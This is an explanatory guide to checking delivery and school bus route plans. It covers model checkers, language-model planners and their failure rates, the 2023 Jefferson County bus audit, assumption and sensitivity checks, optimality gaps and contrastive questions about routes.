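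The dispatcher now knows that the route stays within the limit with 27 slow stops but not with 28. A probabilistic model checker can also work out how often the route would have 28 or more. If each stop independently had a 40% chance of being slow, this would happen on about one day in four. But the result covers only the possibilities that someone put in the model. If nobody included a broken lift that turns one stop into a 40-minute one, the check doesn't count it.

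### VeriPlan

Few dispatchers could write even that short formula. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) lets people without training use a model checker through ordinary language. The user describes a task, GPT-4 writes a plan, and the model checker PRISM tests the plan against the user's rules.

The system's rule translator uses GPT-4 to pick the rules out of the user's request, fit each one to a template in temporal logic and translate the result back into English. The user ticks the rules that are right and asks for new versions of the others. The model checker then tests the plan against only the ticked rules. If the plan breaks any, the user sees which ones and GPT-4 tries again, up to a total of three attempts.

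The user can also use a slider to set how strict each rule is. A plan must satisfy a rule set to 100%, but it can break a softer rule and still count as valid. VeriPlan checks a sample of the rules and is less likely to include the soft ones, so a soft rule can go unchecked. In one test task, participants planned how to escort members of a family through a hospital. The task presented the rule that nobody could travel without an escort as a hospital safety protocol, but one participant set it to 70%. A depot using a system like this should lock the sliders for drivers' hours and vehicle limits.

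Lee and colleagues tested VeriPlan with 12 people recruited through university mailing lists. Each did two of three tasks: the hospital escort, cooking for a dinner party and planning a busy week. For each task they used four versions of the system in random order: the full one, one without sliders, one without the rule translator, and GPT-4 alone. They then rated each version on seven-point scales.

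Participants found the full system significantly more useful than any of the others. They also gave it higher ratings for performance and satisfaction than they gave GPT-4 alone or the version without the translator. Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly. The sliders seem to have mattered least, since removing them significantly lowered only the usefulness rating, and just barely (p = 0.047). Without the translator, five of the 12 participants gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misread their rules and they could not correct it.

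This suggests that people gain little from a model checker if they can't fix its rules, but the study can't support much more than that. Lee and colleagues measured opinions and did not report how many faulty plans or wrong rules participants caught. No version offered the model checker by itself, so it is hard to separate the benefit of checking from the benefit of having control. GPT-4, released in 2023, is also much worse at planning than current models, so the advantage over a plain chatbot would probably be smaller today.

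### How often language models still break constraints

Language models have improved very quickly at well-defined puzzles. Corrêa and colleagues gave several of them 360 planning tasks and checked every plan with VAL. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best of three conventional planning programs solved 234. Of the 45 transport tasks, Gemini solved 30 and the best conventional programs solved 33. Easier logistics puzzles are close to solved. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that its system, running on GPT-5.4, solved every problem in three of four sets and more than 90% in the fourth, which is about depots.

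These puzzles give the model every rule in a formal language and accept any valid plan. In a real company, the rules are scattered across spreadsheets, emails and people's memories. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this harder situation with 31 tasks from paid industrial projects in ten industries. AI agents received the clients' original materials, with identifying details removed, and could question a simulated client. They wrote programs to solve each problem, and a solution counted as feasible only if it satisfied every hard constraint in every test case.

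The share of feasible solutions ranged from 45% for the weakest of the eleven models to 88% for the strongest, Grok 4.6. Feasible solutions averaged 97 to 101% of the quality of those that human experts had delivered to the same clients, so the models fell short of the experts mostly because some of their solutions were infeasible. Even the best model's solutions were infeasible about 12% of the time, which is far too often for a depot to release its plans without a separate check. Newer models may well do better.

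Many of the errors came from misunderstanding the job. Programming and delivery mistakes were the largest category for only two of the eleven models. The agents asked at least 87% of their questions before writing any solver code, although for some models the later questions were more likely to resolve a problem. A dispatcher working with such an agent should therefore look at its first draft and supply any missing information without waiting to be asked.

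*ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 107 operational tasks. Modelling problems, such as missing or wrongly encoded rules, accounted for 54.8% of failures, and transport tasks were among the hardest. When Tso and colleagues made models plan routes without a solver, the most common violation was a missed time window.

Language models can also check plans, but their accuracy depends heavily on the method. In *Self-Guided LLM Reasoning for Error Diagnosis in Vehicle Routing Problems*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted errors in routing problems and asked models to find them. By reading alone, the main model caught 83 to 92% of capacity errors but none of the errors involving time windows or distance limits. When it wrote and ran its own checking programs, it found 90 to 100% of all the errors, depending on the type of problem. The study used old models,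 such as GPT-4.1, and the errors were in the input data, not in finished plans. Still, a dispatcher who wants a chatbot to check a route should ask it to write and run a program that calculates the arrival times, which is much more reliable than asking for its opinion of the route.

### Rules that the checker doesn't have

A checker enforces only the rules it was given, which is a particular problem when the same agent writes both the plan and the check. *VERAS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to schedule 36 operations in a hospital with one robotic scope. The agent omitted the rule that operations in different rooms share the scope from both its planning program and its checks, so the schedule booked the scope for overlapping operations and still passed. At the depot, a similar omission could leave two electric vans booked on the same charger at the same time.

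Ma and colleagues built checks directly from the task description. They also added a second agent that compared the proposed solution with the task description in a fresh session, without the record of how the first agent had reached it. On the tasks from Li and colleagues, average feasibility for the same model rose from 0.57 to 0.67, and on the hard tasks from 0.32 to 0.50. Ma and colleagues had used these tasks while developing their system, so the improvement on new ones may be smaller. They also warn that a fresh agent can miss the same errors as the first. Separate checking still seems worthwhile, and a company buying a planner should ask who wrote the checker and what they based it on.

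A correct total cost doesn't prove that the rules are right. *Beyond Objective Equivalence* (2026) examined 7,347 generated routing programs that had all found the correct lowest cost on a test problem. Of these, 550 (7.5%) had the wrong rules, with 450 leaving one out and 100 adding a false one. A program can leave out a rule and still find the correct cost if the rule makes no difference that day, such as a weight limit when every van is half empty.

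Tests using plans that deliberately broke a rule, such as a route with one customer removed, revealed the faults in these programs. A dispatcher can do the same without any mathematics and could start with a plan known to be good, then make six bad copies, one for each check in the table. One copy might overload a van, and another might send a tall van under the low bridge. If the checker accepts any of the bad copies, a rule is missing or wrong. If it rejects the original, it may be enforcing a rule that doesn't exist.

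Asking people to read the rules is probably less reliable. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults, most of them unfamiliar with formal logic, whether a robot team playing capture the flag would always win if it followed a given set of rules. On average, they were right 45% of the time. Half of the rule sets did guarantee a win, so answering yes every time would have scored about 50%.

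The participants tended to approve the rules they saw, whether the rules were sound or allowed the team to lose, and they were almost equally confident when right and when wrong. Putting the rules into English or drawing them as a tree made no significant difference. Participants had to work out what a whole set of rules would lead to, which is harder than comparing one rule with one sentence, as VeriPlan's users do, so a dispatcher would probably score better than 45% on single rules. The tendency to approve is more worrying than the low score, because it lets through the rules that need correcting.

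Some mistranslations are also hard to see. Suppose a van must not visit a clinic until it has collected a cold box. In temporal logic this is (¬clinic) U coldBox, where ¬ means "not". VeriPlan has one template for "not until" and another for "at some point afterwards". If the translator uses the wrong one, it could produce G (clinic → F coldBox), which lets the van visit the clinic first and fetch the box later. Since a language model also writes the English version that the user approves, the English could match the request even when the formula does not. A dispatcher would easily spot the mistake in a sample route that the checker accepts, such as one with the clinic at stop 3 and the cold box at stop 9.

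A missing rule is even harder to notice, because the user can't see it on the screen. *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* points out that a specification may leave out constraints that people take for granted. Drivers often discover these missing constraints first. When a driver rings to say that the Thursday street market has closed the high street again, the dispatcher can reroute the van and then enter the closure as a constraint, so that the checker rejects that route the following Thursday.

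## Checking the data and assumptions behind a plan

Van 12's route passes a feasibility check only if we assume each stop takes four minutes, so someone has to check that figure separately. A Kentucky school district did very little of this checking in 2023, and hundreds of its buses ran late on the first day of term.

### The first day of school in Jefferson County

Jefferson County Public Schools, the district that covers Louisville, has about 96,000 students and counted 65,000 of them as bus riders. It was short of drivers, so it hired the company AlphaRoute to design new school start times and bus routes that needed fewer. The new routes began on 9 August 2023. *Kentucky school district's bus route meltdown draws public outrage, calls for change* (Schreiner, Lovan and Loller, 2023) describes two girls, in first and third grade, whose morning bus never came. Their afternoon bus was almost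 two hours late, and they got home at 9:15 in the evening. The last students were off the buses by 9:58, according to WDRB, a local television station. The district then cancelled six days of classes (Blad, 2023, *A District’s Bus ‘Disaster’ Highlights a Nationwide Driver Shortage*).

AlphaRoute denies using artificial intelligence for the district, according to WHAS11's *AlphaRoute, the consulting company JCPS used, says it did not use AI*. It used routing algorithms. The distinction matters little here because an AI planner would have depended on the same inputs.

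The school board paid a consulting firm, Prismatic Services, to investigate. The firm's audit, *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, came out in March 2024 and draws on 101 interviews, a survey of principals, and GPS data. It found that 68% of the morning arrivals GPS recorded on 9 August came after the starting bell. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the district had set up the GPS boundaries around its schools badly and some transfer depots are close to schools.

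### The figures that changed

Before designing anything, AlphaRoute sent the district a spreadsheet of questions about its objectives and constraints. A district representative typed in the answers, and AlphaRoute later added its own notes. Prismatic Services compared the two:

| Assumption | District's answer | AlphaRoute's later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Time per stop, however many students are there | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
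| Extra time per student | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the morning bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
| Wait at a school before the next run | "probably 5-10 minutes" | 5 minutes |
| Longest ride | 60-minute target, already relaxed | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet schools |

The auditors took the district's question marks as a sign that the representative did not know what figures the district was using at the time. In WHAS11's *Auditing company blames JCPS and AlphaRoute for August bus fiasco*, AlphaRoute said that most of the issues in the audit came from "direct guidance or approvals from JCPS staff". Both accounts could be true, since a person who doesn't know how long a stop takes can still approve a figure for it.

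The audit gives no measured loading times, so we can't tell which column was more accurate. But every change in the table made it easier to cover the district with fewer buses, which was the objective. Optimistic assumptions are hard to notice because they look like savings. AlphaRoute also made one change in the other direction, lowering the limit on students per bus from 66 to 60 for middle schools and 55 for high schools, which tends to increase the number of buses.

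### Twelve stops and fifty students

In this invented example, a bus makes 12 stops and collects 50 students on one trip to a school. With the district's figures, loading takes 12 × 60 + 50 × 10 = 1,220 seconds, or 20 minutes 20 seconds. With AlphaRoute's figures, it takes 12 × 30 + 50 × 5 = 610 seconds, or 10 minutes 10 seconds. If the district's figures are right, the bus reaches school 10 minutes 10 seconds behind schedule.

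The bus then starts its next run late and loses another 10 minutes 10 seconds. The table assumes that every run is alike and that the schedule has no spare time between runs.

| Run | Behind schedule | Arrival if the plan aims for 5 minutes before the bell | Arrival if it aims for 15 minutes before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 min 10 s | 5 min 10 s late | 4 min 50 s early |
| 2 | 20 min 20 s | 15 min 20 s late | 5 min 20 s late |
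| 3 | 30 min 30 s | 25 min 30 s late | 15 min 30 s late |
| 4 | 40 min 40 s | 35 min 40 s late | 25 min 40 s late |

The wider margin helps only the first run. Spare time between runs would help more. With five minutes in each gap, the bus would be about 26 minutes behind schedule after four runs instead of 41, and with a little over ten minutes the delay would not accumulate.

Buses in Jefferson County normally made three or four runs. In January 2024, 358 of the district's 554 morning buses made three runs, and 306 of its 564 afternoon buses made four. On 9 August, 45% of recorded arrivals were late at schools that started at 7:40, 74% at those that started at 8:40 and 82% at those that started at 9:40. This pattern fits delays accumulating from run to run, but it doesn't prove that loading times caused them, because a driver who got lost on the first run would also have been late for the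 third.

### Late by design

The plan itself allowed some of the lateness. One of the district's answers in the spreadsheet was that a bus could arrive up to 40 minutes after dismissal. Some staff told the auditors they believed AlphaRoute knew this was only for exceptional cases, but AlphaRoute treated it as generally acceptable in its progress reports. Prismatic Services considers this allowance and a matching one for early arrivals in the morning probably the most harmful of the start-time parameters. A bus that arrives 39 minutes after dismissal satisfies the constraint, but the school has to find someone to look after the students until it comes.

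The routes also sent many buses to more than one school with the same dismissal time. The auditors counted how many schools each bus served at each dismissal time. In 335 of the 1,429 combinations of bus and time, the bus served two or more schools, so it had to be late for at least one.

The plan also assumed that every student entitled to a seat needed one. It reserved about 62,700 seats, but drivers counted only 51,109 morning riders in December 2023. The district did not regularly count riders, and one of its leaders said it relied on "gut feeling". With actual counts, it could have assigned more students to each bus than there were seats, as some other districts do, and perhaps used fewer buses without tightening the timetable.

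The plan also failed to meet some of the district's requirements. According to the audit, it left out about 1,500 students who were staying at their old schools under a transitional rule, did not account for equipment that some disabled students were legally entitled to, and scheduled some buses to arrive later than the 40-minute allowance. The checks in the previous section could have caught most of these faults, but not a loading time that was too short.

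### Who reviewed the routes

The executive director of the district's mapping department and a retired chief of staff who had returned as a consultant handled most of the contact with AlphaRoute. The transportation department had almost no part in the planning. Its director told the auditors that he had asked to join the planning team and that the district had refused. Some staff said he was relatively new and had other problems, or that his specialists lacked experience or would not be objective.

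In January 2023, AlphaRoute sent a list of proposed start times and charts of how many buses would be on the road through the day. In the accompanying message, it mentioned using about 570 buses, longer walks to stops and longer rides. It did not say how much longer the walks and rides would be, how long each bus's full route would take or whether the routes followed the district's parameters. The school board approved the new start times in March, before the district had any finished routes.

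The nine coordinators who run the district's bus yards and normally draw up the routes were best placed to find faults. They got access to AlphaRoute's software in the spring but were advised to wait until the routes were finished, and they had one training session in early July. When they saw the routes in mid-July, they found students with no stop, runs that were too long and buses due to arrive late. According to the auditors' dates, the final routes arrived 23 days before school opened. If the coordinators had shared the 33,363 stops equally, each would have had to check about 160 a day, as well as fix any faults.

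The coordinators worked largely by hand, using Google Maps or Waze to estimate how much time a new stop would add and shared spreadsheets to track missing stops. Most buses had completely different runs in the morning and afternoon, often from different yards, and the coordinators had no list showing which yard handled the corresponding run. A coordinator who added a student's morning stop couldn't easily tell whom to ask for the afternoon one.

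### Warnings that nobody used

Several days before school opened, district leaders had a "blue and white report" listing more than 70 schools where they could expect buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. In the auditors' survey, 77% of principals said they had major concerns when they first saw their routes, and of the 101 with any concerns, only seven told nobody. Principals entered problems in a shared spreadsheet, as instructed, but did not believe anyone at headquarters was reviewing it systematically. When one school pointed out that some of its buses would come more than an hour after dismissal, the answer was, in effect, "let's see what happens on the first day of school".

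The district had no backup plan and put no extra staff on its bus telephone line. It did have warnings, but no rule for acting on them. *Findings Regarding JCPS Transportation Efficiency and Effectiveness* (Prieto, 2024), the lead auditor's summary for state legislators, is therefore slightly too simple when it lists "no early warning systems" among the failings. A leader who had decided in June that 20 late schools were too many would have found it harder to wait and see in August.

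Fear may also have kept some people quiet. Employees told the auditors that headquarters discouraged questions, and some feared retaliation for talking to the auditors. *Kentucky auditor releases special examination of JCPS after GOP lawmakers requested it* (Horsley, 2026) reports that a later state examination found a fear of retaliation in the district's culture. That examination covered July 2022 to June 2025 and was not specifically about buses.

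### What AlphaRoute and the district dispute

AlphaRoute rejects much of this account, according to Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024). Its chief executive, John Hanlon, told the outlet that the company delivered what it intended as the final routes in May, and that the district then asked for a new plan with new student data. Emails show that the district sent this data on 13 June and that the plan was ready on 7 July and in the software on 10 July. The lead auditor, Tatia Prieto, replied that the May files were incomplete and were meant to let staff check stop locations.

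This dispute matters more for deciding who is responsible for the failure than for judging the review. Even by AlphaRoute's dates, the coordinators had only about 30 days to check the plan the district used.

The disagreement about missing stops is more important. After the July delivery, district staff added about 5,000 stops, an increase of 15%. The superintendent, Marty Pollio, admitted to reporters that "we did not properly add the time" drivers needed for them (Fortune, 2023). AlphaRoute blames these additions for much of the disruption. Prismatic Services argues that the stops mostly repaired the original plan. It estimates that about 3,000 served the 1,500 students in the transitional group and 200 served two schools that the plan had almost entirely left out. Hanlon calls the claim about the two schools "100% untrue" and says that fewer than 100 students lacked a morning or afternoon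 stop. Neither AlphaRoute nor the district could tell Prismatic exactly why staff had added each stop.

Hanlon also accuses the auditors of a conflict of interest, because Prismatic Services advises school districts on routes and start times. Prieto answers that the firm sells neither algorithms nor routing software. It still has some commercial interest in how districts see routing vendors, so the documents it reproduces, such as the spreadsheet, deserve more weight than its estimates.

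Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit* counts 17 recommendations, of which the district accepted 16. The district objected mainly to Prieto's remarks to the school board. For example, its operations chief called her claim that the district was only 17 drivers short "patently false".

### One page of assumptions

A parameter audit checks the figures that a planner takes as given. It can start with one page listing each assumption, its value in the software, where the value came from, when someone last checked it and who is responsible for it. The value should be copied from the planner's own settings, not from what the company asked for. In Jefferson County, a list based on the request would have shown 60 seconds a stop, while AlphaRoute's notes listed 30.

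The owner should be someone who would notice if the figure were wrong. The yard coordinators could have owned the loading times, and principals the arrival margin. Principals would probably have objected to five minutes, which doesn't leave students enough time to eat breakfast in the cafeteria. The special education department could have owned the time for loading a wheelchair, which AlphaRoute's spreadsheet did not include.

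The district and AlphaRoute completed the first set of parameters in June 2021, more than two years before the buses ran. A page like this would have revealed the three question marks then, and the halved figures as soon as AlphaRoute entered them. Someone would also have had to write down whether 40 minutes was a routine allowance or an exception. A signature next to each figure would have settled the later argument about who approved it. But the page can't show which loading time is correct.

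### Timing real stops

That requires someone to time some stops. In a made-up example, a driver's assistant finds that stops with two students take 50 seconds on average and stops with eight take 98. The six extra students add 48 seconds, so each student takes about 8 seconds and the stop itself takes 50 − 2 × 8 = 34. The run, with 12 stops and 50 students, then needs 12 × 34 + 50 × 8 = 808 seconds, or about 13 and a half minutes, which is between the two estimates.

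This doesn't take many measurements. If stops with similar numbers of students typically vary by about 20 seconds, timing 30 of them gives an average that is probably within 7 seconds of the true average, which is close enough to tell 30 seconds from 60. The assistant should include stops on rainy days, with young children and in the first week of term, because these take longer.

Even an accurate average is not enough for a timetable, because a run scheduled at its average time will take longer than planned on roughly half of all days. The margin before the bell is meant to absorb those delays. AlphaRoute's figures had both shorter loading times and a smaller margin, which left little protection if the loading times were wrong.

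Before the school board approved the start times, the district could have replaced its guesses with measurements taken on the old routes in the spring of 2023. The buses already had GPS, which could also have supplied driving times, though it could not have shown how long drivers would take on roads they had never driven.

### Stress-testing the figures that matter most

Reviewers don't have time to measure everything, so they should find out which assumptions matter most. They can do this with a sensitivity test, changing one figure at a time and recording the effect. The table shows the results for the 12-stop run, starting from AlphaRoute's loading times plus an invented 25 minutes of driving.

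| Change | Effect on one run |
|---|---|
| 60 seconds per stop instead of 30 | +6 min |
| Two more stops, each with a two-minute detour | +5 min |
| 10 seconds per student instead of 5 | +4 min 10 s |
| Driving 10% slower | +2 min 30 s |
| Ten fewer students ride | −50 s |

Here the time per stop is worth checking first, then late additions to the list of stops. The number of riders hardly affects the timetable, though it greatly affects how many seats the district needs.

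The reviewer can also ask how wrong a figure can be before the plan fails. If a plan assumes 30 seconds per stop and has a five-minute margin, the first run stays on time as long as stops average no more than 55 seconds. By the end of the third run, the same five minutes has to cover 36 stops, so the limit falls to 38 seconds, and by the end of the fourth it is 36. Testing each run separately therefore makes the plan look safer than it is over a bus's whole morning.

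A user can re-time existing routes in a spreadsheet with more pessimistic figures to see whether the plan would hold up. Running the planner again with those figures shows how many buses the district would need if they were true. Jefferson County expected to have about 550 drivers, but AlphaRoute's July plan used 567 buses. A second run at 60 seconds per stop, 10 seconds per student and a 15-minute margin would probably have required even more. The school board could then have chosen between later buses, less service and a delayed launch, but it approved the start times without seeing that choice.

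### Trial runs

Jefferson County's bus drivers normally practised their routes in the days before school opened. In 2023 they got no extra practice time, although the routes were new and many were in unfamiliar areas. Their instructions had also grown from about 12 pages to more than 30, but lacked directions from the bus yard to the first stop. Some included turning around in the middle of a street.

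A longer rehearsal would have found these problems, along with driving times that were too short. But an empty bus spends no time loading students, so to test the timetable, the driver has to wait at each stop for the measured loading time and drive all of the bus's runs in order, at the right time of day. Even then, the rehearsal may be faster than a real run, because roads are often quieter before term starts. If there isn't time to rehearse every route, those with the most runs and the least slack should come first.

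Large rehearsals are possible. *Kentucky School Bus Drivers Rehearse 640 Routes Ahead of New School Year* (Acevedo, 2026) describes one on about the scale Jefferson County needed.

A small launch is a better test because it includes real students. In March 2022 the district planned to change start times at a few schools that August, a year before the rest, but it later decided to change everything at once. The early launch would have shown that loading times were too short while only a few buses depended on them, though it probably would not have revealed the problems caused by linking hundreds of routes.

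### Review by drivers

Drivers and coordinators can check things that are hard to measure. Some stops in the plan required students to cross multilane roads without a crosswalk. The software also seems to have treated some daycare centres as students' homes and sent those children to an ordinary bus stop nearby. One principal reported that on 9 August a bus left 40 students half a mile from their daycare. Coordinators also knew which neighbouring schools would block each other's traffic if they started at the same time.

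For this kind of review, a map and a few direct questions are more useful than a 44-page route sheet. Useful questions include "Can a bus turn here?", "Would you let a seven-year-old cross this road?" and "Which school is missing?" Drivers would be less able to spot a fault spread across the whole plan, such as allowing five seconds too few for every student, because each driver sees only one route.

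Families have local knowledge too, and they should be able to get a map corrected without a reporter's help. In August 2026 the district blamed a mapping error for moving a sixth grader's stop to an unsafe road, and it moved the stop back less than 24 hours after a television report (Schanie, *JCPS blames mapping error for moving 6th grader's bus stop*).

Corrections like these can damage a plan, as the 5,000 added stops did. Anyone who adds a stop should re-time the rest of that bus's runs for the day. Changes also need a cut-off date so that drivers can practise the routes they will drive. Pollio said that, in hindsight, he would have stopped adding bus stops after 25 July, according to WHAS11's *'I think we have improved'*. For 2024 the district planned a cut-off towards the end of July.

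## Judging whether a plan is good enough

A plan can satisfy every constraint and rest on accurate data but still waste money. A dispatcher can prove that a plan is infeasible by finding one overloaded van, but proving that it is the cheapest requires ruling out every other plan, which nobody can do by looking at a screen. The dispatcher can still find out how much a better plan could save, compare the plan with alternatives and ask what a particular change would cost.

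### Why looking at the routes is not enough

Take an invented van with only four stops. The table gives the driving times in minutes, which are the same in both directions.

| | Depot | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | – | 10 | 18 | 20 | 12 |
| A | 10 | – | 9 | 17 | 15 |
| B | 18 | 9 | – | 8 | 16 |
| C | 20 | 17 | 8 | – | 11 |
| D | 12 | 15 | 16 | 11 | – |

Suppose the planner proposes the order A, D, C, B, which takes 62 minutes of driving. A careful dispatcher tries to improve it by swapping neighbouring stops. The three possible swaps give routes of 69, 70 and 72 minutes, so the planner's route looks best. But the order A, B, C, D takes only 50 minutes. To reach it through such swaps, the dispatcher would first have to accept a longer route.

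With four stops, the dispatcher could compare all 12 possible round trips, but with 25 stops there are far too many to compare. With 200 vans, the planner also has to decide which van takes which parcel. The best plan may put most parcels on different vans from the plan on the screen, so improving one route at a time may never lead to it.

Liu, Marriott and colleagues (2018) point out in *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction* that people who know the job may not be able to tell whether a plan is the best possible, but they can easily tell which of two plans is better, as long as the objective is clear.

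### Lower bounds and the optimality gap

A solver can rule out better plans without listing them by calculating a lower bound, a total time or cost that no feasible plan can go below. Anyone can do this on paper for the four-stop van. Every round trip uses two legs at each location, one to arrive and one to leave. The two shortest legs at the depot take 10 and 12 minutes, or 22 together. The same sum is 19 at A, 17 at B, 19 at C and 23 at D, so the total is 100. This total counts each leg twice, once at each end, so no round trip can take less than half of it, 50 minutes. The order A, B, C, D takes 50 minutes, so no route is faster.

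In larger problems, the shortest legs don't usually join up into one route, so solvers calculate more elaborate bounds, often by dropping some constraints and solving the easier problem that remains. Dropping constraints can never raise the lowest possible cost, so the lowest cost in the easier problem is a lower bound for the real one. The solver then raises the bound and looks for cheaper plans until the bound equals the cost of the best plan found or time runs out.

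The optimality gap is the difference between a plan's cost and the lower bound, the amount the solver has proved no plan can cost less than. Suppose the plan for ten of the depot's vans costs €1,040 and the lower bound is €1,000. The gap is (1,040 − 1,000)/1,040, or 3.8% of the plan's cost. Some programs divide by the bound instead and report 4%. Another plan could save at most €40, and €1,040 might already be the lowest possible cost.

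Knowing the most that a better plan could save helps the dispatcher decide whether to keep searching. Holding ten vans at the depot for half an hour to save at most €40 makes no sense. But €40 every working day is about €12,000 a year, which might justify a better solver or an earlier deadline for orders.

Besides covering only the problem that somebody entered, the gap has other limits:

- A large gap doesn't prove that a plan is bad, because the bound may be weak. A cruder bound for the four-stop van adds up only the shortest leg into each location, which comes to 46 minutes. The 50-minute route then has a gap of 8%, although it is the best possible.
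- The gap describes the whole plan. The ten vans cost €104 each on average, and a single badly planned route could account for all of the €40.
- The gap covers only the objective. Two plans that each cost within 1% of the minimum can differ greatly in how late the drivers finish or how many customers see an unfamiliar driver.

The last limit can be useful. When the gap is small, several plans may cost nearly the same, and the dispatcher can choose among them based on factors left out of the planner's calculations.

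### When the planner gives no gap

Many heuristics don't calculate a lower bound, and neither does a language model that writes routes directly. Without one, the company can compare the plan with other plans for the same orders. The costs below are invented.

| Plan for the same ten vans | Cost |
|---|---|
| Today's plan | €1,040 |
| Yesterday's routes, adjusted to today's orders | €1,090 |
| Nearest-stop rule | €1,250 |
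| A second solver | €1,015 |

Under the nearest-stop rule, each van drives next to the closest stop still on its list. This usually gives a mediocre plan, so a planner that does worse than the rule has a serious problem. For the four-stop van, the rule happens to produce the 50-minute route, so comparing the two would have shown immediately that the planner's 62-minute route was poor.

The second solver gives the most useful result in the table. Its plan proves that today's plan costs at least €25 more than necessary, which is 2.4% of today's cost. If the second solver had found nothing better, the dispatcher could be somewhat more confident in today's plan, but two solvers that search in similar ways can miss the same improvement. Showing how far the plan is from the best possible cost requires a lower bound, however many plans the dispatcher compares.

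For a fair comparison, the user should keep yesterday's routes for the customers who ordered again, fit in the new customers and calculate the cost with today's data. Yesterday's total cost is a poor baseline by itself, since yesterday may have had fewer parcels or customers who lived closer together. Every plan should also pass the same feasibility checks, but all four could still share the same wrong stop time.

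Software can make these comparisons every morning without taking the dispatcher's time. In the table, the planner beats the nearest-stop rule by about 17%. If that margin is normal but today's is only 4%, the software should alert the dispatcher.

A user who compares today's route with yesterday's may also want to know why it changed. *Why is My Route Different Today?* (2025) presents a method for finding which conditions, such as traffic or a road closure, led a routing program to depart from its standard route. The paper deals with traffic on ordinary road journeys, but the method might also work for rounds with many stops. A short list of reasons is easy to check against local knowledge. For example, if the program avoided a bridge because of roadworks that finished last week, a driver would probably know that the bridge was clear again.

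### Asking "why not serve this customer first?"

People who question a plan usually have an alternative in mind. The question "why this rather than that?" is contrastive, and a solver can help answer it without anyone explaining how the solver works. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) illustrates the reasoning with a vehicle that took road A. We can find out why by considering what would have happened if it hadn't. If every other route would have taken longer, it took road A to save time.

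Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, turn this into a procedure:

1. Turn the question into a constraint.
2. Add it to the original constraints and solve the problem again.
3. Compare the new plan with the original one.
4. Ask another question if the answer isn't satisfactory.

Suppose stop C on the four-stop route is a restaurant that wants its delivery early, and each stop takes five minutes. The planner has chosen the order A, B, C, D. The dispatcher asks, "Why not serve C first?" The solver adds a constraint that C must come first and finds that the best such route is C, B, A, D, which takes 14 more minutes of driving. The dispatcher then asks whether C could at least be second.

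| Question | Best route | Driving | Van reaches C after | Van reaches A after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | A, B, C, D | 50 min | 37 min | 10 min |
| Why not serve C first? | C, B, A, D | 64 min | 20 min | 47 min |
| Why not serve C second? | D, C, B, A | 50 min | 28 min | 55 min |

Driving the original route in reverse gets the van to the restaurant nine minutes earlier with no extra driving time, but A has to wait 45 minutes longer. The dispatcher may know whether A would mind. The planner's objective counted only driving time, so both directions scored the same.

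Krarup and colleagues also studied what people ask about plans. They showed 15 participants plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions. Of these, 151 (89.9%) were contrastive questions that their method could handle. The table lists the number of each type, with examples of how a depot might use them.

| Type of question | Number | Example at a depot | Constraint to add |
|---|---|---|---|
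| Why do this at all? | 75 | Why does van 12 go to the pharmacy? | Van 12 does not visit the pharmacy |
| Why do this now instead of something else? | 35 | Why go from A to B and not to D? | After A, go to D |
| Why not do this? | 17 | Why is van 14 not in use? | Van 14 makes at least one delivery |
| Why at this time? | 14 | Why does the school have to wait until three? | Deliver to the school by noon |
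| Why in this order? | 10 | Why visit the bakery before the café? | Visit the café before the bakery |

A question's wording can leave unclear which alternative the person has in mind. Krarup and colleagues retell the story of Willie Sutton, a bank robber who was asked why he robbed banks and replied that the money was there. His answer explained why he chose banks over other places, but not why he robbed anyone. "Why does van 12 go to the pharmacy?" could mean "Why not van 13?" or "Why today?", and answering each requires different constraints.

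The answer also depends on how much of the plan the solver may change. *RouteExplainer* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and colleagues, 2024) explains why a vehicle went to one stop next and not another. It keeps the route up to that point, forces the alternative leg and finds the best way to complete the rest. This is the right comparison when the van has already made its earlier stops, but before departure it can overstate how much time a change would add. For the four-stop van, the best route with C second takes 63 minutes if the van has to visit A first, but 50 if the solver can also change the first stop.

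A contrastive question can reveal a fault in a plan as well as explain a choice. If the solver adds the requested change as a constraint and finds a cheaper plan, the original plan was not the best, since the new one also meets the original constraints. Small differences are harder to interpret. If a change appears to cost €5 more but the original plan has an optimality gap of €40, the extra cost may only reflect how well each search went. If no feasible plan allows the change, the dispatcher should ask which constraint prevents it, because that constraint may be out of date.

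Language models let people ask such questions in ordinary words. In the system by Kikuta and colleagues, a solver produces the alternative route and GPT-4 describes the differences in total time, the share of stops the vehicle can still reach, and how many legs save distance or meet a time window. Newer experimental systems also turn a human planner's remarks about a stop, an area or a whole plan into preferences that guide the search. The main risk is a mistranslation, such as turning "serve C first" into "serve C before noon". The dispatcher should therefore see the constraint and both plans, not just a paragraph about them. Kikuta and colleagues evaluated their explanations on a tourist's route and did not measure whether the explanations helped anyone find a bad route.

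### Two experiments on trust in routing software

Liu and colleagues measured people's judgement of routing plans. Participants judged schedules for electricians who had to visit customers within set hours while driving as little as possible. The researchers ran a solver on each problem for up to 30 minutes and kept the best schedule it found. They presented these schedules as the work of a "good" solver, and schedules with 30% more driving as the work of a "poor" one.

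In their first experiment, 28 people, half of whom had some familiarity with optimisation or vehicle routing, rated both solvers on problems with 8 or 15 customers. One version of each solver showed only the final schedule. The other also showed an animation of the solver's intermediate schedules and a line chart of the total distance falling during the search.

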